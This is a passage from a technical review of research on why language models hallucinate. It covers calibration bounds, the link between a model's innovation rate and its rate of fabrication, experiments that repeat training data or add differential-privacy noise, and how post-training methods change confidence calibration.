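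### Two neural networks with different results

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two neural language models from 2019, Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, on synthetic biographies for which they again knew every true fact. T5 has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. GPT-2, like most current language models, is a single network that continues a text.

In T5, at a monofact rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. Accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition began. Ordinary training continued to improve accuracy but left hallucination high. A developer who uses the method therefore gives up some accuracy that further ordinary training would have brought.

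In GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repeating examples early in training reduced it by 8–10%, and doing both made no difference. The bound can't explain this, because it holds for every training algorithm and has no term for timing. It limits how low hallucination can go at a given level of miscalibration, but doesn't determine whether a particular model will reach that limit. GPT-2 is built more like current models than T5 is, so its results are more worrying for anyone hoping to use the technique today.

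Miao and Kearns nevertheless suggest that developers should reconsider removing as many duplicates as possible from training data, and that they could put selected duplicates back during post-training. The experiments are a good reason to test this idea on larger models but not yet to adopt it, because GPT-2 got better or worse depending on whether the repetition came early or late.

### When miscalibration raises fabrication

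Training with differential privacy also produces miscalibration, but in a different way. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of training would hardly change if developers left out any one example. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training. A smaller privacy budget, written ε, makes the guarantee stricter and requires more noise.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, reused the bigram experiment to compare this noise with selective upweighting. Each statement listed a person, a food and a place, drawn from 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places. They designated 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations as true, trained a bigram model on 200 examples and had it generate 3,000 statements.

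Upweighting, with each chosen example duplicated ten times, reduced hallucination only modestly, and more upweighting did not always reduce it further. Duplicating an example ten times upweights it more than a single extra count does, yet the effect was smaller than the halving that Miao and Kearns saw. The two experiments differ in size and in the structure of the facts, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the weaker result is a reason to treat the halving as a best case.

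Privacy noise had the opposite effect, and the model hallucinated more as Ramesh and colleagues added more of it. They added noise to the count of every possible transition, including those that never occurred in the training data, and set any negative result to zero. The effect can be large. There are 1,000 possible pairs of a person and a food, and 200 training examples can fill at most 200 of them. With negative results set to zero, Laplace noise of scale 1 adds half a count on average to each of the 800 or more empty pairs. Pairs the model has never seen therefore receive at least 400 counts on average, compared with 200 real counts from the training data.

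This kind of noise miscalibrates the model by giving unseen statements too much probability, while upweighting aims to give them too little. Mis doesn't show the direction of the error, because it adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and those of the training distribution. Suppose noise in the toy world moves 30 percentage points of probability from seen facts to unseen statements, so that each group has 50%. Mis is then 0.30, twice that of the model that gives seen facts 95%, and the hallucination rate is 49.9%, ten times as high.

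This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum rate. In the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, the 2024 bound imposes no minimum, since falsehoods outnumber truths by less than 12 to 1 and the term containing the 300 comes to about 26. The bound therefore does not imply that miscalibration itself reduces fabrication, which falls only when probability shifts away from false statements.

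Ramesh and colleagues found the same tendency in larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data were collected. They then had it write articles on the same topics and checked the individual claims automatically. For topics in AI, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with a privacy budget of 16 and 31.6% with a stricter budget of 8. The figure before any fine-tuning was 32.9%, so fine-tuning with the stricter budget did not improve accuracy. The corresponding figures for science topics were closer together, at 56.1%, 53.6% and 53.5% after fine-tuning.

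Private pretraining had a larger effect. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, got 39.5% of claims right on the science topics, while the similar non-private model Gemma 3 got 50.4%. VaultGemma did hardly better than the largest GPT-2, which got 39.1% and whose training data predate the articles.

In the fine-tuned models, privacy noise also spread the probability of the next word over more candidates, much as it did in the bigram model. But a flatter distribution is not necessarily miscalibrated, since a model that has learned less should be less certain. Much of the harm may come from facts that the model failed to learn. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place. Without noise, the pretrained model could recall a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes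 through the data. With a privacy budget of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in every pass.

### Miscalibration or reduced variety

If miscalibration itself does not reduce fabrication, something that accompanies it in the successful cases must. One candidate is reduced variety, meaning that the model says fewer different things and more of them are things it has seen. In the toy world, miscalibration and reduced variety can be separated. The table below compares a calibrated model with five others. In the repetition row, four of the 80 seen facts (5%) get ten times their usual weight before the probabilities are rescaled.

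| Model | Output consisting of seen facts | Mis | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 0 | 19.96% |
| Favours all seen facts equally | 95% | 0.15 | 4.99% |
| Repeats four seen facts | 85.3% | 0.25 | 14.7% |
| Recites all 80 seen facts | 100% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Recites only 40 of them | 100% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Moves probability to unseen statements | 50% | 0.30 | 49.9% |

The hallucination rate follows the second column and has no fixed relation to Mis. A model that recites 40 facts is three times as miscalibrated as one that recites 80, but no more truthful. So the reduction comes from making fewer new statements, and losing variety among the facts the model knows brings no benefit. Likewise, the model in the birthday example that always answered 1 January was badly miscalibrated and no more accurate. When Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, repeated the n-gram experiment,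 the share of outputs absent from the training data exactly matched the hallucination rate.

Repeating four facts is an inefficient way to reduce hallucination, since Mis rises by 25 percentage points and hallucination falls by only about five. The four facts grow from 4% to 29% of the output, and everything else shrinks in proportion, including the other 76 facts that the model knows. Outside these four facts, the output is false exactly as often as before, about 21% of the time. This is the "yay" mixture again, with four true statements in place of one meaningless word. It improves the average over everything the model generates but does not help a user who asks about something else.

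The reduction in T5 was larger than the 26% that dilution achieves in this example, so a neural network may do more than dilute. It could, for instance, become more confident in facts that were not repeated. Testing this would require measuring hallucination only on the examples that were not repeated. Miao and Kearns acknowledge the risk that output will favour the repeated facts. They compare it with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic strengthened its model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

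A model that makes fewer new statements may also make fewer new true ones. This hardly matters in the setting of Kalai and Vempala, because an arbitrary fact that the model hasn't seen is almost impossible to guess. It matters more in science, where existing data often make some untested ideas much more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework to include such ideas. If the ideas a model proposes are true with average probability γ, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false proposal, or one discovery per fabrication at γ = ½. A developer who suppresses all of these proposals equally reduces discoveries and fabrications in the same proportion.

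Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested how repetition affects discovery. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, to name a material from its chemical elements and desired properties. They tested it on materials added to a public database after the training data were collected. They counted a combination of elements as a monofact if it appeared once in the training set.

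When the model went through the data once, it made more discoveries as the monofact rate rose, but this advantage disappeared when it went through the same data three or five times in the second stage of fine-tuning. The extra passes increased discoveries at low monofact rates, but a single pass worked best at high rates. Miao and Kearns found that upweighting reduced hallucination most at these same high rates, so the two effects may well compete.

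The evidence for such a conflict is indirect, however. Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the whole training set equally. This would not change a bigram model, but it can make a neural network more likely to memorise its examples. Calibration error rose with the monofact rate under repeated training, but they measured expected calibration error, which normally compares a model's confidence with its accuracy and differs from Mis. They did not test whether repeating only a few examples has the same drawback.

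## The view that giving up calibration is not enough

In the toy world of 100 facts, a model's hallucination rate followed the share of its output that was new and had no fixed relation to its miscalibration. In May 2026 Das and Srivastava proved that much the same holds for arbitrary facts in general. They showed that a model can't avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration as long as it still makes statements that were absent from its training data.

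### Innovation and its link to hallucination

Das and Srivastava use Kalai and Vempala's 2024 setting, where a model generates statements without a prompt and its training data contain no errors. U is the set of all statements, true or false, that do not appear in the training data. The model's innovation rate, g(U), is the total probability it gives to these statements, and the model innovates if g(U) is above zero. The missing mass, p(U), is the probability that the training distribution gives to U. For the calibrated model in the toy world, both are 20%. For the model that gives seen facts a total probability of 95%, g(U) is 5%, but the missing mass is still 20%.

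Three implications connect innovation with calibration and hallucination. The simplest is that a hallucinating model must innovate. Everything in the training data is true, so every false statement belongs to U, and the hallucination rate can't exceed g(U).

Calibration also leads to innovation if there is any missing mass. The training distribution gives some probability to a true statement that is missing from the training data, so the average probability in that statement's group is above zero. A calibrated model gives every statement in the group that average, including the missing one. By contrast, Kalai and Vempala's bound guarantees that a calibrated model hallucinates only if the missing mass is larger than the bound's error terms.

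The remaining implication, from innovation to hallucination, holds with high probability under two assumptions. The first is sparsity, meaning that at most K statements are true. The second is that, given the training data, every unseen statement has the same probability q of being true. If U is the set of unseen statements, the expected number of true statements in U is q|U|. This is at most K, so q is at most K/|U|. A model that innovates gives some probability to at least one unseen statement, and that statement is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. In the toy world, K is 100 and |U| is 10,000, so this probability is at least 99%. The probability is over which unseen statements are true, with the training data and the model fixed.

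Das and Srivastava therefore call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination. The exception is a model that adds very few new statements and happens to be right about all of them.

Kalai and Vempala had already pointed out that most language models give every string some positive probability, so they hallucinate with positive probability too. This doesn't matter if the probability is tiny, so the more useful results are about how often a model that innovates must be wrong.

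### Two bounds on the hallucination rate

Let H be the set of false statements, so that g(H) is the hallucination rate, and choose a failure probability η between K/|U| and 1. Das and Srivastava's main bound is that, with probability at least 1 − η,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(η|U|)).

Each unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, so on average at most that fraction of the model's innovation falls on true statements. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the fraction on true statements exceeds 1/η times this limit is at most η.

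For the calibrated model in the toy world, K/|U| is 1%. With η = 5%, the factor in brackets is 0.8, so the model hallucinates in at least 16% of its outputs with probability 95%. The bound is much tighter when there are more falsehoods. With a million facts, a trillion unseen statements and η = 1%, at least 99.99% of what the model adds to its training data is false. The hallucination rate also can't exceed g(U), so the two rates are then practically equal, whereas miscalibration sets no such upper limit.

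Their other bound holds with probability at least 1 − K/|U|:

g(H) ≥ g(U)/(K + 1).

The proof shows that the bound holds whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on a few. If no unseen statement gets more than g(U)/(K + 1), the true ones, of which there are at most K, get at most K/(K + 1) of the total, and the rest goes to false statements. If one statement gets more than g(U)/(K + 1), it is very probably false, and its probability alone is enough to meet the bound.

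This second bound is much weaker. In the toy world, it guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about 0.2%, with probability 99%. Das and Srivastava present it as a guarantee for cases where the failure probability must be very low, but the main bound gives the same 0.2% when η is 1.01%, so the second bound only raises the confidence from 98.99% to 99%.

They also compared the two rates in an experiment with n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous n − 1. They trained models with n from 2 to 7 on 2,350 short customer reviews and asked a human judge and four language models whether each output could be a review. For every judge, the share of outputs that failed this test closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak support for the theory because the judges were mostly separating readable text from garbled text and did not check any facts. Models with a larger n also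 copy longer passages, which makes their output both more readable and less new.

### Why more data alone does not help

The simple form of Kalai and Vempala's bound requires unseen statements to have the same expected probability as well as the same chance of being true. Kalai and Vempala also proved a version that needs only the equal chance of being true, but its error term grows with the number of training documents, n. As Das and Srivastava restate it, the term is

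K(n + 1)/(η|U|).

With a million facts, a trillion unseen statements and η = 1%, this term reaches 1 at about 10,000 documents, and the bound then no longer requires any hallucination. One might conclude that a large enough corpus could remove the problem.

Das and Srivastava make the same weaker assumption, but n does not appear in their bounds. In the older proof, n limits the amount of probability that averaging can shift from unseen facts to seen ones. Das and Srivastava don't need this step because they start from g(U). The growth in the older term was also partly avoidable, because n in that term is the number of different facts in the training data, which can't exceed K however large the corpus becomes.

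More data can still reduce hallucination by reducing g(U), but only if the model also makes fewer new statements. In the toy world, increasing the sample from 160 to 500 documents would cut the average missing mass from 20% to about 0.7%, and a calibrated model's innovation rate would fall with it. But if unseen statements still made up 20% of the output of a model trained on the larger sample, nearly all of them would be false.

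Das and Srivastava also derive a bound in terms of the missing mass, but it is much looser. It states that g(U) is at least p(U)/(K + 1) − Mis. The factor K + 1 covers the worst case, in which one unseen fact shares a group with K seen ones, so a calibrated model gives the unseen fact only a small part of the group's probability. In the toy world, the bound guarantees an innovation rate of at least 0.2% for a calibrated model, and a miscalibration of 0.2 percentage points removes that guarantee. The results are therefore much more informative when one can measure g(U) directly.

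A developer can do this without knowing the true distribution, by generating text and checking how much of it appears in the training data. Exact matching would count a reworded fact as new, so Das and Srivastava also tried counting an output as new only if another model scored its similarity to every training statement below 0.95. This method might count a false statement as old if it differed from a true one only in a date.

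### What this means for the two escapes

Abstention lowers a model's hallucination rate because IDK is not a new factual claim, so replacing a guess with IDK moves probability out of U. This also explains why two models in the birthday example had almost the same δ but very different error rates. The model that always abstains has an innovation rate of zero, while the model that always answers 1 January has a rate of 20%, the same as the calibrated guesser.

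This reasoning depends on treating IDK as something the model has already seen. Kalai and Vempala ensure this with their empty fact, which counts as observed even if every training document contains a fact. Das and Srivastava omit the empty fact to simplify their notation. Read literally, their definition would count IDK as an innovation whenever it was absent from the training data, and a model that always abstained would then have an innovation rate of 100%. They conclude that only a model that never innovates can avoid hallucination entirely. This conclusion is compatible with abstention only if the empty fact is restored.

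Upweighting, which Miao and Kearns tested, reduces hallucination only to the extent that it lowers g(U), as repeating four facts did in the toy world. In their GPT-2 experiment, late repetition made hallucination worse. If the theory's assumptions hold for the synthetic biographies used there, GPT-2 must have made more new statements after the repetition. Counting those statements would be a simple test of this prediction.

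Miscalibration that leaves g(U) unchanged does not reduce hallucination. Suppose a model in the toy world gives 40% of its probability to one seen fact, 40% to the other 79 and the usual 20% to unseen statements. Its miscalibration is 0.39, well above the missing mass of 0.20, so the 2024 bound no longer implies that it hallucinates. It still hallucinates in 19.96% of its outputs, the same rate as the calibrated model. Das and Srivastava's main bound has no term for miscalibration, so it still implies a rate of at least 16%, with probability 95%.

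They apply the same idea to retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it responds. If one treats the model and its documents as a single system, everything in the documents counts as seen. This makes U smaller, but the system will still hallucinate if it makes claims found in neither the documents nor the training data.

### New statements that follow from learned rules

The obvious reply is that many new statements are true, and a model can correctly classify them as true. Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts from their theorem for this reason. People know that they can derive a new inequality from the rules of arithmetic but can't derive the title of a real book that way, and Kalai and Vempala think language models may be able to represent this difference too.

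A model that has learned to multiply could write 312 × 47 = 14,664 without having seen it. Any other answer would be false, so true statements are still sparse. But the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails, because the rules of multiplication determine which answer is right.

Das and Srivastava have a version of their theorem for cases where this assumption holds only approximately. If an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, K/(η|U|) becomes rK/(η|U|). But for a statement that the model can derive with certainty, r is at least |U|/K, and the bound no longer constrains the model. This is correct, since a model that generates only correct new multiplications always innovates and never errs.

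Das and Srivastava's framework also defines a fact as any statement with positive probability under the training distribution, and a hallucination as any other statement. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate if it produced a correct multiplication that Wikipedia doesn't contain. They write that any attempt to generalise beyond the training data inevitably leads to hallucination. This is a real result about false claims when the facts are things like lunches and birthdays, but it is partly a consequence of the definition when the statements follow from rules.

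*No Free Lunch* makes this reply precise. One of its measures of how far a model goes beyond its training data, the "out-of-sample mass", is the same quantity as g(U). If the set of true statements belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, a learner can match or exceed the training distribution's out-of-sample mass while keeping its hallucination rate below any chosen level. The learner lists every set of facts in the class that is consistent with the training data, and considers only models that put very little probability outside any of those sets. With enough data, the training distribution meets this condition, so the learner can always find a model with at least as much out-of-sample mass. This doesn't help with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because their VC dimension is too large.

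The same paper also gives an argument for hallucination that does not assume calibration. It shows that, even when all the training data are true, any rule for choosing between two particular models can, with probability above one third, pick one that always hallucinates over one that never does.

Research on language generation in the limit leads to a similar division. In this framework, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, a learner sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can eventually stop making errors if the language comes from a known countable list, one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such a list is a form of prior knowledge because it makes some unseen strings better guesses than others. If any infinite set of strings could be the true language,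 the candidates would be uncountable and the guarantee would not apply.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most collections of languages, a generator that covers its whole target language must also produce invalid strings. Allowing a low error rate can sometimes widen coverage. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, let a generator keep making mistakes as long as their share of the output tends to zero. When the training examples leave out most of the target, their generator comes close to covering all of it, whereas the best known coverage guarantee for an error-free generator approaches zero. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection for which no amount of hallucination improves coverage.

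All these results concern learners that see only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for any countable list, a generator that also receives examples of invalid strings can cover the whole target without error, and they suggest that feedback in post-training could serve the same purpose as these examples. Das and Srivastava interpret hallucination as the result of innovating without feedback about what is true, and they expect that such feedback could reduce hallucination in a model that continues to innovate.

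## Which calibration is lost when post-training reduces fabrication

Post-training, the stage at which developers can give a model feedback about what is true, can lower hallucination but often leaves models worse calibrated. Kalai and Vempala present this as a tradeoff, and for arbitrary facts the lower bounds do imply one. However, the bounds concern calibration to the corpus, whereas nearly all measurements of post-trained models concern confidence calibration, and a model can lose either one while keeping the other.

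### Losing one calibration and keeping the other

One model in the birthday example outputs the correct date for 80% of the people it is asked about and IDK for the other 20%. Its hallucination rate is zero, but δ is 20% because its training text never contains IDK. If a user also asks for its best guess each time and its confidence in that guess, the model reports 100% for the dates it would output anyway, which are all correct, and 1/365 for the guesses it would otherwise withhold, of which one in 365 is correct. Its confidence calibration is therefore perfect.

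The table compares this model with three others that know the same dates. The four models differ in what they output about unseen people and in the confidence they report for those dates. The confidence error is the average gap between reported confidence and accuracy, including for guesses the model withholds.

| Output about an unseen person | Reported confidence in the date | δ | Confidence error | Hallucination rate |
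|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random date | 1/365 | 0 | 0 | 19.95% |
| Random date | 100% | 0 | 19.95% | 19.95% |
| IDK | 1/365 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| IDK | 100% | 20% | 19.95% | 0 |

The last model is odd because it abstains on dates for which it reports high confidence, but it completes the set of combinations. The value of δ depends only on a model's outputs, while the confidence error depends only on what it reports about its guesses. In this example, reducing the hallucination rate to zero requires a δ of nearly 20%, but the theorems don't require any confidence error.

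The same holds beyond birthdays. Any calibrated model can be given a rule that replaces every answer below 70% confidence with IDK. Of its answers with 80% confidence, 80% are still right, because the rule removes every answer at some confidence levels and none at the others. The model now makes fewer errors, and IDK appears more often in its output than in its training text, but its confidence is as accurate as before. The rule also withholds some correct answers.

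Calibration to the corpus and confidence calibration nearly coincide in a common case, which is why people treat them as one property. In this case, the model answers every question, its training text always gives the right answer, and its probability for an answer is taken as its confidence. The right answer then has a probability of 1 in the text, and every other answer has a probability of 0. Calibration to the corpus requires that responses to which the model gives a probability of 70% have an average probability of 70% in the text, which here means that 70% of them are right. Confidence calibration requires the same, though usually only of the model's top answer. The two properties differ when the model can abstain, because the probability of IDK shows how often the model declines to answer, not how likely any particular date is to be right. Confidence then has to come from another source.

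### Calibration to which text?

Calibration to the corpus also depends on which corpus is used. Kalai and colleagues prove their general theorem for any training distribution without errors, and they compare their training examples to the dialogues used in distillation, where one model learns from another's conversations. The theorem therefore applies equally to post-training text.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the birthday model on dialogues that give the date for everyone whose birthday the model has learned and IDK for everyone else. The model learns to do the same. All of its responses and all the responses in the dialogues now have a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero when measured against the dialogues, but it is still 20% when measured against the pretraining text. The bound for the dialogues doesn't require any hallucination, because the classifier built from the model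 accepts every valid response and rejects every wrong date.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the responses in example dialogues, normally by minimising the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The argument that pretraining makes δ small therefore still applies, with δ now measured against the dialogues. The fine-tuned model may have gone from being calibrated to the pretraining text to being calibrated to the dialogues. Reinforcement learning is different because it maximises a reward, and there may be no text for the model to match.

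If the writers of the dialogues answer questions that the model can't answer, a model calibrated to the dialogues will guess, just as the base model did. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination at first and later raised it. One would expect the later rise if a model gradually learns to answer whether or not it has the knowledge, although other explanations are possible.

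### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer option, grouped the options by probability, and checked what fraction of each group was correct.

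The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such a comparison in one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

where the sum runs over the groups b, n_b is the number of predictions in a group and n is the total. Before post-training, GPT-4's ECE was 0.007, so its probabilities were off by 0.7 percentage points on average. After reinforcement learning it was 0.074, or 7.4 points, about ten times as much. Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI found that the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions of a range of exams.

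This measures confidence calibration. The formula resembles the one for Mis, but it compares the model's probabilities with correctness rather than with the training text. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's curves in support of their theory but acknowledge in the caption that a multiple-choice test does not measure the calibration they study. The test also has no IDK option, so it would not show a change in how readily the model abstains.

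The evidence that post-training reduced GPT-4's hallucination also concerns a different kind of error from the one the bounds cover. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and sayings, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. Models learn such falsehoods from text that repeats them, whereas the bounds assume that the training text contains no falsehoods and concern facts that the model has hardly seen. GPT-4 became more truthful about misconceptions and less well calibrated on exam questions, but this doesn't establish that it traded calibration for truthfulness on arbitrary facts.

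### Miscalibration in two directions

Accounts of post-training agree that it harms calibration but seem to conflict on whether it reduces hallucination. Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2024 that it lowers hallucination but worsens calibration. In his 2025 talk on the later work by Kalai and colleagues, Vempala agreed that it reduces both hallucination and calibration, but added that current evaluations penalise "I don't know" as heavily as an error, so a model will guess. FAR.AI, which published the talk, states in its summary that post-training makes hallucination worse, destroys calibration and rewards confident guessing.

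Both can be true, because a model can depart from its training text in either direction. In the version of the birthday example where half the training text's answers about each person are IDK, the calibrated base model also abstains half the time, even for people whose dates it has learned. Post-training might teach this model always to give a date, or to abstain only for people who were not in the training text.

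| Model | IDK | Right | Wrong | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated base model | 50% | 40.03% | 9.97% | 0 |
| Always gives a date | 0 | 80.05% | 19.95% | 40% |
| Abstains only on unseen people | 20% | 80% | 0 | 50% |

Post-training a model to always answer and post-training it to abstain both destroy its calibration to the corpus, but the first doubles the hallucination rate and the second eliminates it. The model that always answers scores slightly higher on a test that gives a point for a correct date and nothing for any other response, so a developer who selected models by such a test would choose the one that fabricates.

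The table also suggests that losing calibration to the corpus is not bad in itself. Both post-trained models answer every question about people they know, whereas the training text answers only half of these questions. This difference accounts for 40 percentage points of δ in each model and doubles the number of right answers.

Losing confidence calibration is more harmful, because users and developers rely on confidence to decide which answers to trust. The change in GPT-4's ECE is therefore worrying regardless of the theorems. But ECE, like δ, doesn't measure the direction of an error, so we can't tell from the figure of 0.074 alone whether the model has become overconfident or underconfident.

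### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in freely written answers, rather than the probability of a single letter on a multiple-choice test. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that the largest group's answer is right on 70% of the questions where semantic confidence is 70%.

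This is still confidence calibration, but it is closer than the GPT-4 test to the calibration in the bounds, because both concern meaning rather than wording. For a model that never abstains, the two kinds of calibration should be nearly the same on questions whose training text reliably contains the right answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level ones, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for the maths problems, after writing out their reasoning.

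Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. A small base model may get most of SimpleQA wrong, but its 50 answers to a question then vary enough to indicate low confidence. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

A comparison covered three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one that people or other models preferred. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning is also a form of post-training, so this result suggests that the loss of confidence calibration comes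 from the training objective rather than from post-training as such.

### Why the objective matters

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models are well calibrated with an argument much like the one Kalai and colleagues give for δ. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. It could lower its cross-entropy loss by giving its leading answer less probability in those cases. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect confidence calibration exactly when no such adjustment, at any confidence level, would lower this loss. Kalai and colleagues' argument for δ covers adjustments at only one threshold.

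The proof doesn't establish that training finds these adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that it does when the adjustments are easy to learn, which requires that the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. They tested this on GSM8K by training small add-ons to five Qwen base models to predict each model's answers from the question alone. When the add-on predicted the answers well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

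Models that reason before answering usually can't make this prediction, and base models lost their calibration on maths problems when they wrote out their reasoning, becoming underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave other answers. Reasoning can therefore break confidence calibration without any post-training, which complicates comparisons between base models that answer directly and assistants that reason.

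Reward-based training puts no comparable pressure on a model to be calibrated. Suppose the information a model has makes one answer 60% likely and another 40% likely. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives them exactly these probabilities. If the model samples its answers, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time, so a reward for correct answers favours it. All 50 of that model's responses agree, so its semantic confidence is 100% on questions where it is right 60% of the time.

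In this example, training reduces errors from 48% to 40% without any abstention, but it ruins the model's probabilities as a measure of confidence. So there can be a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of calibration. Giving up this calibration doesn't help with birthdays the model has never seen, because no date is likelier than another. The model can still report its confidence accurately by other means, such as stating "60%" next to its answer. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test stated confidence, and they note that their theory does not rule out calibration in models trained by reinforcement learning.

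Abstention also creates a problem for the semantic confidence measure. The procedure for grouping answers leaves unchanged any response that doesn't address the question, so IDK would form its own group. A model that output IDK 50 times would have a semantic confidence of 100% and count as wrong. The birthday model that abstains on every unseen person would therefore appear badly overconfident, although it never states a falsehood. Abstention was probably rare in these experiments because the prompts contained five example questions with answers, but anyone who applies the method to assistants that abstain would need to score IDK separately.

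### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation compared

Comparisons between released models can mislead because their developers used different data as well as different methods. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) avoids this by training one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, separately with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning) on identical data from seven benchmark tasks. Earlier reinforcement learning had degraded the starting model's calibration, and supervised fine-tuning restored it.

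Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but mainly by raising accuracy. For example, a model that is 95% confident in every answer has a gap of 15 points when it is right 80% of the time and 5 points when it is right 90% of the time, but its confidence is no more informative.

Fine-tuning could restore calibration without lowering accuracy. On GSM8K, the model's accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.62% when it was fine-tuned on its own correct solutions, but fell to 83.09% when it was fine-tuned on the dataset's original solutions. This is good evidence that the damage from reinforcement learning is reversible, at least in a small model.

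Supervised fine-tuning can, however, make confidence scores less reliable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 216 combinations of three datasets, six models and twelve ways of scoring confidence, and found that fine-tuning could change the quality of the scores substantially. In a further test with ten passes through the training data, a measure of how well the scores ranked answers could fall by up to 0.290 from one pass to the next. An argument by Nakkiran and colleagues about the loss on new data may explain this drop. Developers of base models usually stop training before that loss starts to rise, but repeated passes over a small dataset can push a model past this point. The explanation is uncertain because the ranking measure doesn't test calibration directly.

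*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that the effect of each method also depends on when one measures confidence. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same pool of maths problems. The supervised version learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The reinforcement learning version received a reward for each correct final answer. The third version used on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each word or word fragment.

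Li and colleagues measured confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrated on a few candidates for the next token. They took this score before the model began to reason and checked whether it was higher for problems the model went on to solve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen solved problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. After the model finished, they compared a majority vote over many solutions with a vote among only the most confident 10%. The table gives averages over four sets of competition and other maths problems.

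| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions voting | Accuracy, most confident 10% voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on the problems it would fail, giving an AUROC of 0.320. Treating low confidence as a sign of success instead gives 0.680, higher than for any other version, so the confidence still carried information about success. Once the solutions were complete, this model's confidence was more useful than any other version's, and relying on it raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points.

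The distilled model showed the opposite pattern. Its confidence was informative at the start, but late in the reasoning it became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. Supervised fine-tuning gave the clearest benefit during reasoning on the competition problems. Abandoning solutions when confidence dropped cut the text generated to 30% of the usual amount. This raised the supervised fine-tuned model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, from 18.84% to 26.90%. The same cut raised the reinforcement learning version's accuracy only from 21.59% to 22.88%.

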